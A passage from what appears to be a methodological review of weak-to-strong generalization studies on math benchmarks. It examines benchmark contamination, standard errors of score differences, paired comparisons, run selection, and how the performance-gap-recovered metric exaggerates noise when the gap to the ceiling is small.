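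Of the weak-to-strong experiments, Yuan and colleagues' study is the most exposed to contamination, because all of its students were Qwen2.5 models and MATH-500 was its main test. A student that has memorized the true answer can give it despite a wrong label, which would look like pseudolabel correction but wouldn't happen on a new problem. The small teacher's advantage over the untuned 32B model also held on Minerva Math, where it was about 9 points and where Wu, Zhang and colleagues found almost no sign of memorization. *CRITICL*'s results on MATH with Qwen2.5-72B need the same caution about contamination.

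Yang and colleagues used Llama 2, Gemma and Mistral models, Shi and colleagues used Llama 3 and DeepSeek, and Sun and colleagues used Llemma. None of these is a Qwen model. The 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B is reassuring, but it comes from one small model, and a 70-billion-parameter student may have memorized more.

### How large a difference has to be

Many of the gains on MATH are also small enough to be chance. If a model's true accuracy is p and the test has n problems, the standard error of its score is

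√(p(1 − p)/n)

At 15% accuracy, the standard error is 1.6 points on 500 problems and 2.0 points on the 313 problems of Yang and colleagues' OlympicArena test. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is √2 times as large, or 2.3 and 2.9 points.

Several of Yang and colleagues' gains on MATH are smaller than one standard error of the difference. With Mistral-7b as supervisor, the student trained on all the weak solutions beat the supervisor by 0.8 points, and the best filtered student beat it by 1.2. ORPO's gains with the three supervisors were 1.0, 1.8 and 2.2 points. But the best student beat Llama2-7b by 9.6 points, which is far more than chance would explain.

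This calculation is often too pessimistic, because both models take the same test. If they solve mostly the same problems, a lucky draw of easy problems raises both scores and leaves the difference alone. Only the problems that exactly one of them solves matter. If model A alone solves a of them and model B alone solves b, the standard error of the difference is

√(a + b − (a − b)²/n) / n

Suppose A solves 75 of 500 problems and B solves 85, a difference of 2 points:

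| Only A solves | Only B solves | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.6 points |
| 20 | 30 | 1.4 points |
| 62 | 72 | 2.3 points |

In the first row the difference is more than three standard errors, and in the last, where the two models' successes are unrelated, it is less than one. Two fine-tuned copies of the same model probably fall between these. Liu found a correlation of 0.67 between the errors of repeated samples from one model on MATH, and a correlation that high would reduce the standard error from 2.3 points to about 1.3. The student's gain from the preference stage on OlympicArena, from 37 problems solved to 49, would then be about 2.4 standard errors instead of 1.4. The papers report totals but not which problems each model solved, so a reader can't do the paired calculation.

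Neither version accounts for variation between training runs or for picking the best of many runs, and several of these results come from a single run. Shi and colleagues tried 15 second-stage settings for Llama 3 on MATH. If all 15 had been equally good, with the same correlation of 0.67 between their results, the best would still have scored about 2 points above their average.

### Small gaps and low ceilings

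PGR magnifies this noise because it divides by the gap between the weak model and the strong ceiling. For Llama 3 on GSM8K, Shi and colleagues' weak model scored 74.80% and the ceiling 80.36%, a gap of 5.56 points. Their second stage raised the student's accuracy from 80.28% to 81.50%, which raised PGR by 22 points, from 98.6% to 120.5%. The standard error of a single score here is about 1.1 points of accuracy, or 20 points of PGR. For the DeepSeek pair, whose gap was 27.3 points, the same 1.2-point gain in accuracy would have raised PGR by only 4.5 points.

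Errors in the ceiling also affect PGR. The final PGR for Llama 3 would have been 101% if the ceiling had been one standard error higher, and 150% if it had been one standard error lower. The abstract's claim of "up to 100% PGR on some models" is safer than the figures in the tables.

A larger test shows that such figures are fragile. On MATH-500, the first-stage DeepSeek student scored 21.2% against a ceiling of 19.6%, a PGR of 119.5%. On about 5,000 problems, the student scored 19.96% against a ceiling of 20.12%, a PGR of 98.5%. Shi and colleagues attribute the lower values on the larger test to the weak model's drop from 11.4% to 9.34%. But using 11.4% in the formula instead barely changes the PGR, to 98.2%. The PGR is lower because the student no longer beats the ceiling. Their best second-stage student still beats it by 1.2 points, which is about one and a half standard errors even on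 5,000 problems if the scores are independent.

A student can also beat the ceiling without luck, because the ceiling is only the score from one way of training on true solutions. That score depends heavily on who wrote the solutions. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the same 7B model on two sets of mostly correct solutions covering all levels of MATH, and it scored 20.6% with one and 31.4% with the other. Either score could have served as the ceiling. If the weak model scored 15% and the student 25%, the PGR would be 179% with the lower ceiling and 61% with the higher one.

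In Shi and colleagues' Llama 3 experiment, the weak supervisor's solutions presumably passed some of the effects of Meta's instruction tuning to the student, while the ceiling model learned only from a few thousand reference solutions. So a PGR above 100% may mean that a well-trained small model writes more useful solutions than the benchmark's authors did, and it doesn't mean that weak answers are better than true ones.

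A fairer ceiling would use the true answers in the same procedure as the weak ones. Yang and colleagues came close to this when they filtered the student's own solutions with the answer key instead of Gemma-2b's answers. Filtering with the key scored 4.65 points higher, with the same model, source of text and kind of training.
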